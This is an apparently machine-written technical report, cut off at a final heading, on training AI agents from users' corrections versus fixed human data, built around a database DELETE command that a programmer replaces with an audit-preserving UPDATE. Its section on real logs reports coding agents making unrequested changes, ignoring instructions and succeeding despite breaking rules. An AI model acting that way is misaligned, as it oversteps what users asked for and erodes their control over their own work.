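# Training AI agents on the corrections users make to their work, compared with training on fixed human data

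## Proposals, corrections and the ways a model learns from them

People who use an AI agent often correct its work before they rely on it. Training on user corrections means using records of those corrections to adjust the model behind the agent, so that its later work needs less correction. The established alternative is to train on static human data, a fixed collection of human work or labels that a developer gathers before training and that the model's own use does not update. People usually produce static data for pay or for some unrelated purpose, whereas they make corrections while getting their own work done. It is not yet clear whether this makes corrections better training material, and most of the evidence comes from code editors.

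### A database command and its correction

A programmer asks an agent to remove inactive accounts from a firm's database. The agent writes a command in SQL, the standard language for querying and changing databases:

```
DELETE FROM users WHERE status = 'inactive'
```

The command does what the request literally asks for, and it erases the accounts for good. But the firm must keep its records for audit, so the programmer changes the command before running it:

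```
UPDATE users SET deleted_at = now() WHERE status = 'inactive'
```

The new command leaves every account in the table and stamps it with the time it was removed. The firm's other software can then treat stamped accounts as deleted, while an auditor can still read them.

The *context*, x, is everything the agent sees when it acts, which here means the request and perhaps a description of the table. The *proposal*, y, is what the agent produces for that context, the DELETE command. The *final version*, y′, is what remains when the user has finished with the proposal, the UPDATE command. The *correction* is the change from y to y′. If the programmer had run the DELETE command unchanged, the final version would equal the proposal (y′ = y) and there would be no correction. The programmer knew a rule about audits that was missing from the request, and the agent lacked that information. Much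 of the argument about corrections depends on such gaps between what the user knows and what information the agent has.

An *interaction log* is the time-ordered record of contexts, agent actions, user actions and messages. For this episode, it would probably contain more than the two commands. The agent might query a column that does not exist, read the error message and count the inactive accounts before proposing the DELETE. The programmer might type half of the UPDATE, undo it to check a column name, and start again. A *raw trajectory* is one such sequence, unfiltered and with failed attempts included, so a person or program has to find x, y and y′ in it.

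### How a language model learns

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) given the tokens so far, and it writes by picking one token after another. A language-model agent runs such a model in a loop. *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent into three parts: the model, which decides what to do; the harness, which is the software that gives the model context and carries out its actions; and the workspace, which consists of files, applications and records that change as the work goes on. In the example, the database is the workspace, and the harness is the program that passes the request to the model and shows the programmer the DELETE command. This definition is broad enough that it can include a system that only answers questions. It can also include an autocomplete tool that fills in code at the cursor and then waits,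 but that is a minimal agent, and results from such tools may not carry over to agents that work for hours.

**Supervised fine-tuning** (SFT) is further training that raises the probability of given target outputs. With the final version as the target, and T tokens in it, the loss that training tries to reduce is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P_\theta(y'_t \mid x,\, y'_1, \ldots, y'_{t-1})$$

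where θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Each term is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really does come next in the target. If UPDATE is a single token and the model gives it a 10% chance of coming first, that token adds 2.3 to the loss; at 90% it would add only 0.1. Lambert, in *Course Prereqs*, a primer on these methods, notes that only the tokens of the response count towards the loss, while the prompt merely conditions the prediction. From the example, then, SFT uses x and y′ and discards y. The DELETE command becomes less likely only because UPDATE becomes more so, and the probabilities have to add up to one.

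The same formula applies to static human data. If a paid expert had written the same UPDATE command without seeing the agent's attempt, the loss would be identical. A developer can therefore use the same algorithm to fine-tune one model on corrections and another on archived human work, and compare the two sources of targets.

**Learning from preference pairs** uses two outputs for one context, one of which somebody has marked as better. The usual model of such judgments gives each output a score r and turns the difference in scores into a probability:

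$$P(y' \succ y \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y') - r(x, y)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Training makes the observed preferences more probable, either by fitting r as a separate reward model or, in direct preference optimization (DPO), by computing r from the language model's own probabilities relative to those of a frozen reference copy. This method uses all three pieces of the example and widens the gap in score between the UPDATE and the DELETE. Usually, a developer draws both outputs from a model and pays an annotator to choose between them. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, point out that with user edits the model supplies only one output and the user writes the other, which changes both the theory and the results. The trainer also has to infer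 the programmer's preference from the edit, because the programmer never stated one.

**Reinforcement learning** needs no target text. The model produces outputs of its own, each output earns a number called the reward, and training shifts probability towards outputs that earn more. The quantity to maximize is the expected reward under the model's own behaviour:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[R(x, y)\big]$$

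In the example, the reward could be 1 if the programmer accepts the command unchanged and 0 otherwise. It could also be the negative of the *edit cost*, which measures how much the user changed. Counting words separated by spaces, the programmer replaced one, removed one and inserted four, so the edit cost is 6 and the reward is −6. Training then uses only this number and not the text of the UPDATE command. The reward indicates that the DELETE went badly but not what would have gone better, so the model improves only if it later happens to produce something like the UPDATE and receives a higher reward.

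### From search rankings to code editors

The idea is older than today's language models. Shivaswamy and Joachims (2012), in *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning*, described systems that learn from a user who returns a slightly better result, though not necessarily the best one, such as a reader who fixes a few phrases in a machine translation. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, applied the idea to language-model agents. Their framework, PRELUDE, leaves the model frozen and uses past edits to infer a written description of what the user likes. They avoided fine-tuning because a separate model for every user would be expensive, and changing a model after its safety tests could invalidate the results. Misra and colleagues, some of whom had worked on PRELUDE, later took up fine-tuning. Both groups ran their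 experiments on simulated users.

Companies that make coding tools have begun training models on how real users respond to their output. In September 2025 Cursor described how it trains Tab, the autocomplete model in its code editor, on which suggestions users accept or reject. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report that Tab handles over 400 million requests a day. They contrast Cursor's approach with that of most other providers, which use static datasets or paid labelers. By March 2026 Cursor had extended the approach to Composer, its coding agent, with new versions as little as five hours apart, according to Jackson, Trapani and colleagues in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. The same month GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting platform, announced that from 24 April it would train on data from individual users of its Copilot assistant unless they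 opted out. The data include outputs "accepted or modified by you". GitHub had begun training on data from Microsoft employees within the preceding year and reported higher acceptance rates in several programming languages.

Some of these methods don't train on corrections in the strict sense. Cursor's reward for Tab, for example, depends on whether the user accepted the suggestion, which is a less detailed signal than the user's corrected text.

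### The thesis in four premises

The fullest statement of the case for corrections is *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, May 2026), a paper from the Chinese technology company Tencent. It uses C₀, C₁ and C_N for what this report calls x, y and y′. The researchers fine-tuned a code-completion model on final versions extracted from editor logs, and the share of suggestions that users accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. They also make a broader claim, based on four premises, that the scheme fits any agent whose users are responsible for the outcome.

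1. **Static human data has a ceiling.** It is expensive to extend, and a model that imitates a fixed collection stays within the knowledge of the people who made it.
2. **Raw logs are too noisy to imitate.** Deployed agents generate huge records of real work at little cost, but trial and error fills them, and a model that copied them whole would copy the failures too.
3. **The final version holds what the proposal lacked.** In repairing the agent's work, users put in the "missing knowledge", such as a rule of the firm that nobody had told the agent.
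4. **Users who answer for the result make it right.** They are "accountable stakeholders", who have to live with the command they run, and so they keep working on it until it is correct.

The premise about a ceiling echoes *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), in which the reinforcement-learning researchers Silver and Sutton expect "experience", the data an agent generates by acting in its environment, to overtake human data as the source of progress. Corrections fit this view only in part. Silver and Sutton object to rewards that rest on human prejudgement, where an expert rates an action without waiting to see its effects, and the programmer who replaced the DELETE before it ran made much the same kind of judgement. (They do concede in a footnote that human data and experience are "not exact opposites".) So a reader could accept their argument about the limits of human data yet doubt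 that corrections escape those limits. Corrections might still be worth having because users make them anyway and nobody has to pay an annotator.

Some training methods require a stronger version of the premise about accountable users than others. Dong and colleagues treat the final version as ground truth. Misra and colleagues assume only that edits are "of reasonable quality", because users have a stake in their own tasks, and allow that a user may stop well short of the best answer. Shivaswamy and Joachims assume even less. Their basic model requires only that the result the user returns be better than the one the system offered. That is enough for preference pairs, but SFT trains the model to reproduce y′, so it requires something close to the ground-truth assumption. Suppose the programmer had been in a hurry and had only changed each account's status from 'inactive' to 'deleted'. This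 correction would be better than the DELETE because it keeps the records, but it would be a poor target for SFT because it loses the date of removal, which the auditors may want.

Training on a user's correction can make a model worse even when the correction is right, because the user may have relied on information the model didn't have. Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Feedback*, examined clinicians' edits to notes that an AI product had drafted from 30,000 medical encounters. They estimate that more than 45% of the notes contained at least one edit with no support in the material the model had seen. The clinician may well have been correct, having examined the patient or read a new lab result. But when Jeong and colleagues fine-tuned models on unfiltered edits in a partly synthetic dataset of hospital summaries, the models produced more unsupported content.

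The audit rule has the same structure. If the table description in x lists a deleted_at column, the model can learn to stamp the account instead of erasing it wherever such a column exists. If x contains only the request, SFT on this correction teaches the model to keep records whenever someone asks it to remove them, even when the customer is legally required to erase them.

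## What fixed collections of human work can and cannot teach

The first premise, that static human data has a ceiling, combines several complaints. One is that nobody adds to the collection. The others are that the people who made it worked on different problems from the agent's, that it shows none of the agent's own mistakes, and that its makers had no stake in the answer. A developer can fix any one of these without fixing the rest, so it matters which of them limits what a model learns.

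### Four sources of human data

| Source | Who chose the contexts | Whose mistakes it shows | Why people did the work | Whether collection continues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web archives | The authors, for purposes of their own | The authors', where the record keeps them | To publish something or finish a job | The web grows, but each dataset is a snapshot |
| Paid demonstrations | The developer | The demonstrator's, if any | For pay | While the developer keeps paying |
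| Paid edits of model output | The developer | Those of the model that wrote the drafts | For pay | While the developer keeps paying |
| User corrections | The users, through the work they bring | The deployed model's | To get a result they can use | While people use the agent and share their logs |

Paid editing is hard to classify as either user correction or fixed human data. A developer could take 10,000 drafts from the model it wants to improve and pay programmers to fix them. The edits would address that model's errors, as user corrections do, but they would be a fixed set made for money. If training on them worked as well as training on users' corrections, the benefit would come from correcting the model being trained, and the premise about accountable users would matter little. Paid programmers would still miss some errors. One who saw only the request to remove inactive accounts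 would probably approve the DELETE command, because only someone at the firm knows about the audits.

A fixed dataset can also contain people's edits to a model's drafts, and *LIMI* (Xiao, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes something close to this. Four doctoral students in computer science worked with OpenAI's GPT-5 on 78 tasks in software development and research, continuing until each task succeeded. The records include failed steps and the recovery from them, but the failures are GPT-5's, and the model fine-tuned on the records was GLM-4.5. Edits can become outdated even when the drafts come from the model being trained, because it makes different mistakes after a round of training. The developer can commission new edits, but the dataset is then no longer fixed, and it differs from user corrections mainly in who chose the tasks and why people did the work.

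### Cost and supply

Expert data is expensive. Snorkel AI, which sells ready-made training datasets, has reached a valuation of more than $3.5 billion, and its revenue has grown about eighteenfold, according to *大模型竞争进入下半场* (姚, 2026), a report in China's *Science and Technology Daily*. But the price per example depends on how a developer uses the experts. Snorkel and the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center built a model that screens patients for HER2-positive cancer to find candidates for clinical trials. The experts wrote eight rules for classifying patient records and labelled 3,200 records by hand to test and refine the rules. The model was 93% accurate.

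To collect corrections, a developer needs a product that people use every day, permission to keep their logs, and a way to find the corrected version, y′, in those logs. Corrections look nearly free compared with paying annotators, but a company without a popular product may well find annotators cheaper.

The argument about supply concerns web text, which is a different kind of data. In 2022 Villalobos, Ho and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI predicted in *Will we run out of data?* that developers would use up high-quality text by 2024. Their revision of June 2024 moved the date to between 2026 and 2032, with a median of 2028. They estimate that Google's index holds about 250 billion web pages with some 7,000 bytes of plain text each, or roughly 500 trillion tokens in total. They assume that between 10% and 40% of this is good enough to train on, and that repeating the text makes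 it worth three to five times as much as a single pass. This gives about 300 trillion usable tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The largest training sets of 2024 held around 10 trillion tokens and were growing 2.4-fold a year, a rate at which they would reach 300 trillion in just under four years.

The first forecast failed because two of its assumptions were too pessimistic. Carefully filtered web text trained models better than curated books and papers, which made the stock of usable text about five times larger. Developers could also train models on the same text repeatedly with little harm. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a later report commissioned by Google DeepMind, concludes that human-written text might run out by 2030 but that training data overall will not, because developers can also use images, video and synthetic data. Supply is tighter in some languages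 than in others. *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026) reports that Chinese accounts for only 1.3% of web content.

None of this is a strong argument against fine-tuning on human work, because the forecast is about pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns from trillions of tokens of general text. The 78 records in LIMI average 42,400 tokens each, for a total of 3.3 million, about a hundred-millionth of the estimated stock. Corrections would not easily fill a gap in pre-training data either. Interaction logs face legal obstacles and are split among competing platforms, the same two reasons Villalobos and colleagues left private data such as instant messages out of their estimate.

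### The knowledge of the people who made the data

The SFT loss does not favour doing better than the people who wrote the targets. A model trained on a large collection can still know more than any one of them, because the collection pools the work of many people, so the limit that Dong and colleagues see in those people's knowledge is less strict than it sounds. The limit also applies to corrections, since the user who wrote y′ has limited knowledge too.

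Corrections do change whose knowledge the model learns from. No public archive contains the audit rule if the firm never published it, and last year's archive can't describe software released last month. The user also starts from the agent's proposal, and people can sometimes recognize and fix a flaw in a solution they could not have written themselves. The final version may then be better than either the user or the model could have produced alone. This would somewhat raise the limit on how good the model can become, but it would still depend on users who can tell good work from bad.

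### Errors that compound

A demonstration shows what an expert did in the situations the expert reached. In the database example, the agent queried a column that doesn't exist and had to deal with an error message. A programmer who knows the table rarely causes that error, so archived sessions would contain few examples of recovering from it. Such a mismatch between the inputs in training and the inputs in use is called *covariate shift*. For an agent, it tends to get worse during a task because each action changes what the agent sees next.

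Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, set out how much this can cost. Take a task of T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and let C be the expected total cost. Suppose that a model trained by imitation picks a wrong action with probability e, averaged over the situations the *expert* reaches. Then

$$C(\text{model}) \le C(\text{expert}) + eT^2$$

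With e = 0.01 and T = 50, the extra cost is at most 25, the same as failing completely on half of the steps.

In an extreme case that reaches that figure, the model gets the first step wrong half the time but makes no other mistakes while it stays on the expert's path. Its error rate, averaged over the expert's 50 steps, is still 1%. But half the runs go wrong at the first step, and if the model never recovers, each of those runs has a cost of 50, so the expected cost is 25. If the model instead has a 1% chance of error at every step, and still never recovers from the first error, the expected cost is about 11.

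The bound is much lower when e measures mistakes in the situations the *model* reaches:

$$C(\text{model}) \le C(\text{expert}) + ueT$$

Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If a mistake affects only one step, u = 1 and the extra cost is at most 0.5. If even the expert can't repair the damage, such as after running the DELETE command on a database without a backup, u can be as large as T, and the bound goes back to 25.

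Ross and colleagues propose DAgger (dataset aggregation) to reduce the model's error rate in the situations it reaches itself. The trainer first fits a model to expert demonstrations, then lets the model act and asks the expert what to do in each situation it reaches. The trainer adds these answers to the earlier data, fits a new model to all of it, and repeats the cycle. The formal guarantee requires a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT and adds a constant to the bound, so the 0.5 figure illustrates how total error scales rather than predicting how any real agent would perform.

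DAgger's guarantee is also relative to the expert. It removes the penalty for straying from the expert's path but does not cover performance beyond the expert's skill. Dong and colleagues cite Ross and colleagues to support the claim that imitation limits agents to their demonstrators' capabilities. But Ross and colleagues' theorems are about unfamiliar situations, and they give no reason to think that corrections would lift a limit on skill.

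User corrections resemble DAgger's data because they start from contexts that the deployed agent encountered, but they are less complete. DAgger's expert supplies an action at every step, whereas a user typically repairs the end result. The UPDATE command, for example, doesn't show the agent that it should check column names before querying them. Much of the evidence also comes from autocomplete, where errors have little room to build up because the model stops after each suggestion. If corrections help there, it is probably because the contexts are realistic or the targets are good, not because they prevent errors from compounding.

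### When plain imitation is enough

The eT² bound describes the worst case, and imitation can do much better. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analysed imitation with the logarithmic loss, which is the loss that SFT uses. They obtained a bound in which T doesn't appear:

$$J(\text{expert}) - J(\text{model}) \le 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

J is the expected reward, n the number of demonstrations, and R the largest total reward that a run can earn. |Π| is the number of policies (rules for choosing actions) that training can choose from, and δ is the chance that the bound fails. The proof limits the chance that the model departs from the expert at least once in a run, whereas older proofs added up errors step by step. In the extreme case above, a model that gets the first step wrong half the time would fit the demonstrations so badly that a handful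 of them would be enough to rule it out. If every step can earn up to 1, then R = T and the shortfall grows in proportion to T, as it does for DAgger when u = 1.

This result assumes that the expert always acts the same way in the same situation and that the available policies include the expert's. It also assumes that the model shares its parameters across steps, as language models do, so longer tasks don't require a larger set of policies. Foster and colleagues prove that under these conditions, no method that consults the expert during training can outperform plain imitation on every problem.

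Human users don't fit the first two assumptions well. They solve the same problem in different ways, and when an expert varies like this, the number of demonstrations needed can grow with the square of T. Asking the expert for more help during training doesn't remove this problem in general. The expert may also know something the model doesn't, in which case the available policies may not include the expert's. For example, no rule based only on the request can reliably determine whether a firm needs UPDATE or DELETE. The penalty may then again grow with the length of the task, depending on how one measures the misfit.

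Foster and colleagues tested the theory on a simulated walking figure and an Atari game, and found that imitation did not get significantly worse as the tasks got longer. It did get worse with length in a text task that required the model to close nested brackets in the right order. They attribute this to the expert needing a more complex policy for longer strings.

Foster and colleagues also constructed cases in which interaction helps a great deal. In one, the expert's first move is very hard to copy, but any mistake is easy to correct on the second move. Plain imitation needs many demonstrations to learn the first move, while DAgger can learn the correction from a few. They call the example "somewhat contrived", but a coding agent may face a similar situation if it can't reliably guess which file contains a bug but could learn to notice that it has opened the wrong one.

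### Corrections from a stronger model

In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), working with Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, tested the idea on coding agents. They first checked whether covariate shift occurs by comparing the histories of student models' runs with those of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the expert the students had learned to imitate. The histories diverged sharply from about turn 10 to turn 30 and continued to diverge after that.

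*Training Robust Multi-Turn LM Agents with On-Policy Expert Corrections* presents a version of DAgger suited to language models. Lauffer and colleagues explain that in the classic method, the expert supplies only one action at a time. This leaves no finished run for unit tests to check, and the expert has to process a fresh history at every step. In the new method, the student starts work on a bug, and the expert takes over at a random point within the first 30 turns and finishes the job. The expert sees the student's history but isn't told that another model wrote it. Lauffer and colleagues keep a run only if the repaired program passes all its tests, and they train the student only on the expert's part.

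The main student was a 32-billion-parameter model that had already learned from 2,000 of Claude's runs. Its results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, depended on what it learned from next:

| Further training data | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None | 31.2% |
| 3,000 complete expert runs | 36.0% |
| 961 corrections and 961 complete expert runs | 39.0% |
| 961 corrections and 2,000 complete expert runs | 40.0% |

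The model trained on the best mixture solved 20 more of the test's 500 problems than the model trained on the 3,000 complete runs, although the mixture contained slightly fewer runs. The difference is modest, but smaller models with 7 billion parameters showed a similar relative gain. The benefit disappeared when Lauffer and colleagues also trained on the student's part of each run (31.8%). Training only on the student's own successful runs made the 32-billion-parameter model worse.

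The "expert" here was a stronger model, so the experiment supports training on corrected situations but provides no evidence about accountable users. The 961 corrections were themselves a fixed set, and they worked best alongside ordinary demonstrations. They would lose some of their value as training proceeds, because the student's half of each run would look less like its current behaviour. Lauffer and colleagues suggest collecting corrections in several rounds or continuously.

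### Records of finished work

An archive can also fail because it leaves out most of the work. GitHub first trained its Copilot model for predicting a programmer's next edit on internal pull requests, the bundles of edits that programmers submit for review. The model performed worse than an ordinary language model without the extra training. It tended not to edit unfinished code or the line that the programmer was typing, and it often suggested nothing.

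GitHub blames several gaps in the data. A pull request shows the final state of the code but not the steps in between, the timing of each change, or the abandoned edits and half-finished rewrites. Pull requests also contain almost no cases in which the right action is to leave the code alone. This last gap can hardly explain why the model was so timid, since a model trained on so few of these cases should suggest too many edits. The lack of unfinished code seems a more likely cause.

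GitHub then recorded the editing sessions of internal volunteers. Fine-tuning on these produced the first model to beat the untuned ones, and a small set of good recordings worked better than a larger, less curated one. The remedy was therefore another collection of human work, and the volunteers did not need to correct an agent. Unlike the earlier data, the recordings showed code in the same state as the code the model would be given in use.

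Zed, which makes a code editor of the same name, ran into a similar problem with commits, the saved snapshots of a project's code. It used a language model to reconstruct a plausible sequence of edits behind each commit and trained its own edit-prediction model on the results. The sequences were "too clean" and lacked the typos, second thoughts and self-corrections of real programming. Zed kept the commits for evaluation and switched to training on editing contexts from users who had opted in, with targets written by a stronger model rather than taken from the users' own edits.

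Neither company has published scores for the failed approach, so it's hard to say how much training on the archives hurt performance. Both cases suggest that records of finished work teach a model little about work in progress. But a fixed set can still be good, as the data from GitHub's volunteers suggests.

### Small curated sets and automatic checks

LIMI is a more striking example of what a small dataset can do. Fine-tuning GLM-4.5 on its 78 records raised the model's average score on AgencyBench, a test of long programming and research tasks, from 45.1% to 73.5%. The same model reached only 47.8% after training on 10,000 examples from another dataset for coding agents. Xiao and colleagues conclude that agents learn from carefully selected data rather than from large amounts of it.

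This gain may be overstated. AgencyBench has only ten tasks. One is to build a web version of the board game Gomoku, and the sample query Xiao and colleagues use to illustrate their demonstrations is also a request for a Gomoku game, so the training set and the test may overlap. The students also recorded their sessions in the same command-line tool that the researchers later used for the test. On other benchmarks, without access to that tool, the fine-tuned model averaged 50.0%, compared with 48.7% for the original. GLM-4.5 may mostly have learned to organize long tasks in one environment. That is still a useful result from 78 examples, and a developer who needs an agent for a single environment may not need a stream of corrections.

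Reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check lets a model learn beyond fixed human data without any users. The model trains in the situations that its own actions create, and tests provide the reward. *AI in 2030* credits reinforcement learning with breakthrough results on several benchmarks. It also predicts that developers will use computing power to generate much of the data for training models to reason, so the amount of human data could grow much more slowly. Training on checkable tasks fits Silver and Sutton's "era of experience" better than training on corrections does, because the reward depends on what happens when the program runs.

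Dong and colleagues object that such rewards are "evaluative" and not "instructive", since a failed test, unlike a correction, doesn't contain the fix. Runs that pass the tests can also be poor training material. Lauffer and colleagues found that some successful runs contained long loops of repeated actions, such as reading file after file. When they left these runs in the training data, the 32-billion-parameter model's score fell from 40.0% to 36.4%. They fine-tuned on the runs, but expect reinforcement learning to have the same problem.

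Developers can also train models without users' corrections on the many tasks that have no automatic test. After fine-tuning on the volunteers' sessions, GitHub continued with reinforcement learning, using a large reasoning model to grade each suggested edit against written criteria. Because this grading doesn't require a known correct edit, GitHub could train on far more code than the volunteers had produced. Its staff revise the criteria as they find new kinds of unhelpful suggestions.

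Tests and graders can apply only the standards that somebody has given them. The DELETE command runs without an error and leaves no inactive accounts behind, so it would pass a test based on the request alone. A developer who knew about the audits could add a test for missing records, and reinforcement learning could then use that test on any number of tasks. But the developer may not learn that the records matter until a user replaces the DELETE command.

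## Why raw interaction logs are poor training examples

A deployed agent's log shows real tasks and the current model's own mistakes, but it also records everything else that happened, and nobody meant most of it as an example. For the database task, the log might look like this:

| Time | Source | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 10:02 | Programmer | Asks the agent to remove inactive accounts |
| 10:02 | Agent | Queries a column that doesn't exist |
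| 10:02 | Database | Returns an error message |
| 10:03 | Agent | Counts the accounts whose status is 'inactive' |
| 10:03 | Agent | Proposes the DELETE command |
| 10:04 | Programmer | Types half of an UPDATE command, then undoes it |
| 10:04–10:15 | | No activity |
| 10:15 | Programmer | Fixes a spelling mistake in an unrelated query |
| 10:16 | Programmer | Asks the agent to spare accounts less than a year old, then withdraws the request |
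| 10:17 | Programmer | Replaces the DELETE with the UPDATE command |
| 10:17 | Editor | Reformats the file automatically |

A trainer who wants the correction needs only the request, the DELETE and the UPDATE. SFT on the whole log would also raise the probability of every other step in it, because the loss does not depend on whether a step helped.

### What a model learns from each kind of noise

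The failed query is the most obvious problem. A model that imitates it becomes more likely to guess at column names. The log also shows the agent's recovery, but the loss gives the guess and the recovery the same weight. Keeping only successful runs doesn't solve this. *GeoDisaster* (2026), a study of agents for disaster response, points out that a run can break a rule and still succeed because later steps make up for it. A model that imitates such runs learns to tolerate violations.

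Other steps, like the spelling fix, do no harm but don't contribute to the result. A model trained on them can learn to edit files that nobody asked it to touch, or to keep taking steps without making progress. Lauffer and colleagues removed runs with long loops from their training data. These made up 3.6% of the runs for the larger model and 8.5% for the 7-billion-parameter model. The smaller model solved 13.3% of the problems in SWE-bench Lite before training, 17% after training without the loops, and only 11% after training with them. A loop contributes many nearly identical steps to the loss, so a few loops can have a large effect.

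Changes of goal are harder to spot because they can look like corrections. If the programmer had not withdrawn the request to spare newer accounts, the final command would have included a condition on the account's age. Training the model on that command paired with the original request would teach it to add the condition when nobody had asked for it.

Some log entries come from neither the user nor the agent. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models, warns against computing the loss on tool output. A model that learns to predict a database's results may start to invent them instead of running the query. Some researchers do train agents to predict tool output, but as a deliberate side exercise to teach them how a terminal behaves. Other software can also steer the agent. *Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Meta in which a second model watches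 a coding agent and inserts advice that the user can't see. If the log leaves out that advice, the agent will seem to have corrected itself.

Finally, a user's silence is ambiguous. If the log had ended at 10:04, a trainer could not tell whether the programmer had accepted the DELETE, gone to ask a colleague about it, or given up on the agent. The trainer could count silence as approval, but the DELETE would then become a training target. Counting silence as rejection would discard good work that needed no comment.

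### What real logs contain

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers who agreed to publish their work with coding agents. The sessions contain 229,000 user prompts and 2 million tool calls, such as reading a file or running a command. In sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for 50.2% of prompts users interrupted the agent or pushed back.

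What the users objected to is less clear, because the label "correction" covers both users who point out an error and users who change the requirements. A language model assigned the labels. On a sample of 100 prompts, it agreed with human judgement 79% of the time about whether the user was pushing back, and 67% of the time about the kind of pushback. In a separate classification of whole sessions, users changed their goal partway through in 4.6% of sessions where the agent wrote nearly all the code and 8.0% of the others.

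Of the code the agents produced, 59.4% survived into the users' commits. Users deleted 29.8% and the agents overwrote 8.1%, which leaves less than 3% that users rewrote directly. So corrections like the programmer's UPDATE, where the user types a better version over the agent's, seem to be rare in these logs. More often, users delete the code or tell the agent to redo it. The count could miss cases where users deleted a passage and rewrote it elsewhere, but in a check of 100 deletions, 92 did not reappear in the commit in any form.

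Users also ask for many things besides code. The most common specific request was to explain existing code (18.2% of prompts), followed by Git version-control operations (12.6%), new code (12.1%) and debugging (12.1%). An explanation doesn't produce an edited file, so there may be no final version to learn from.

SWE-chat also shows how missing sessions can distort a dataset. If a developer abandons the agent's work entirely, the session never reaches the public repository. A language model rated the success of the recorded sessions at 73.2 out of 100 on average. Baumann and colleagues calculate that if 20% of all sessions had failed completely and gone unrecorded, the true average would be 58.6. The developers were also early adopters of one logging tool, and about 16% of the sessions come from the repository of the company that makes it.

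Lv, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaForge*, examined 16,000 sessions. A quarter came from SWE-chat, so the two sets of figures are not independent, and half came from an internal assistant. Among sessions in which the user wrote more than once, 38.7% contained an explicit correction, and the average number of tool calls was 99. Lv and colleagues sorted the corrections by cause:

| Cause | Corrections |
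|---|---|
| Lost context | 7,000 |
| Wrong approach | 2,100 |
| Wrong format | 1,900 |
| Ignored instruction | 714 |
| Hallucination | 316 |

Lost context accounts for nearly 60% of these corrections. The name suggests that the agent had the information and lost track of it. If so, most of the corrections repeated something already in the log, and relatively few supplied the "missing knowledge" that Dong and colleagues hope to learn from. The counts are rough, though, because Lv and colleagues searched for typical correction wording, which would miss indirect corrections.

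People also step in for reasons that have little to do with the agent's knowledge. Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, recorded 20 people who each did 20 web tasks with an agent's help. In this dataset, CowCorpus, the agent averaged 7.1 steps and the user 1.6 on tasks the researchers set, compared with 6.1 and 0.9 on tasks people chose themselves. (The paper also gives a total of 1,476 human steps, about three times what these averages imply.) Some users stepped in to fix a wrong click or break a loop, and others because they noticed a preference they hadn't stated, such as a brand of toothpaste. Others took over to get past a captcha or an awkward menu, or to prevent a mistake they had seen before.

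How often people intervened also depended on the person, and Guo and colleagues found four styles. "Hands-off" users rarely intervened, while "hands-on" users intervened often. "Takeover" users stepped in late and tended to finish the task themselves, and "collaborative" users made short interventions and then handed control back. If a hands-off user doesn't intervene, that is therefore weaker evidence that they approved of the agent's work than if a hands-on user doesn't. Guo and colleagues left out the hands-off group when they trained models to predict interventions.

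Agents often misbehave even in logs that weren't selected for complaints. Nanda and colleagues ran classifiers over about 42,900 randomly sampled runs of Meta's coding agent and found at least one kind of misbehaviour in 29.2%. The agent failed to follow instructions in 16% of runs, repeatedly misused tools in 14%, made changes that nobody had requested in 6.6% and got stuck in loops in 5.2%. The mix of faults varies by model, so a filter tuned to one model's logs may work less well on another's. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, failed to follow instructions less often than Claude Sonnet 4.5 but got stuck in loops more often.

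### How much imitating every step hurts

In *RSIBench-Data*, Meng, Du and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to design training data for another model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base. Before training, the model solved 12% of a set of 100 problems from SWE-bench Verified. It solved 39% after training on final actions, but only 8% after training on every turn.

Meng and colleagues warn that other parts of the training changed as well, so they can't attribute the difference to the choice of steps alone. Another of their experiments shows that faulty data could also cause such a low score. A different model solved 33% of a harder set of problems without further training, but only 8% after training on data from which a faulty converter had dropped the tools' replies. The comparison also used runs from a strong AI model rather than users' logs. It makes it plausible that imitating every step can do serious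 damage, but gives little idea of how much to expect.

Tao, Chen and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect better in *SWE-Lego*. They fine-tuned models on about 18,000 runs by a stronger coding agent, and compared training on every step with *masking* the steps that led to an error message. A masked step stays in the context, where the model can see it, but is left out of the loss, so the model doesn't learn to produce it. Masking raised the SWE-bench Verified score of an 8-billion-parameter model from 40.2% to 42.2% and that of a 32-billion-parameter model from 50.4% to 52.6%. Tao and colleagues did not mask steps whose errors came from reproducing a bug or running tests, because a failing test can be what the agent needs to see.

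The gain is much smaller than the 8 points that Lauffer and colleagues' larger model lost when they stopped masking the student's part of each run. One likely reason is that Tao and colleagues masked only the visible mistakes of a strong agent, whereas Lauffer and colleagues masked all the work of a weaker one. Lauffer and colleagues' setup is probably closer to training on a deployed agent's logs, because the steps in those logs come from the model that the developer wants to improve. But masking made no difference to their 7-billion-parameter model.

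### One repair after forty steps

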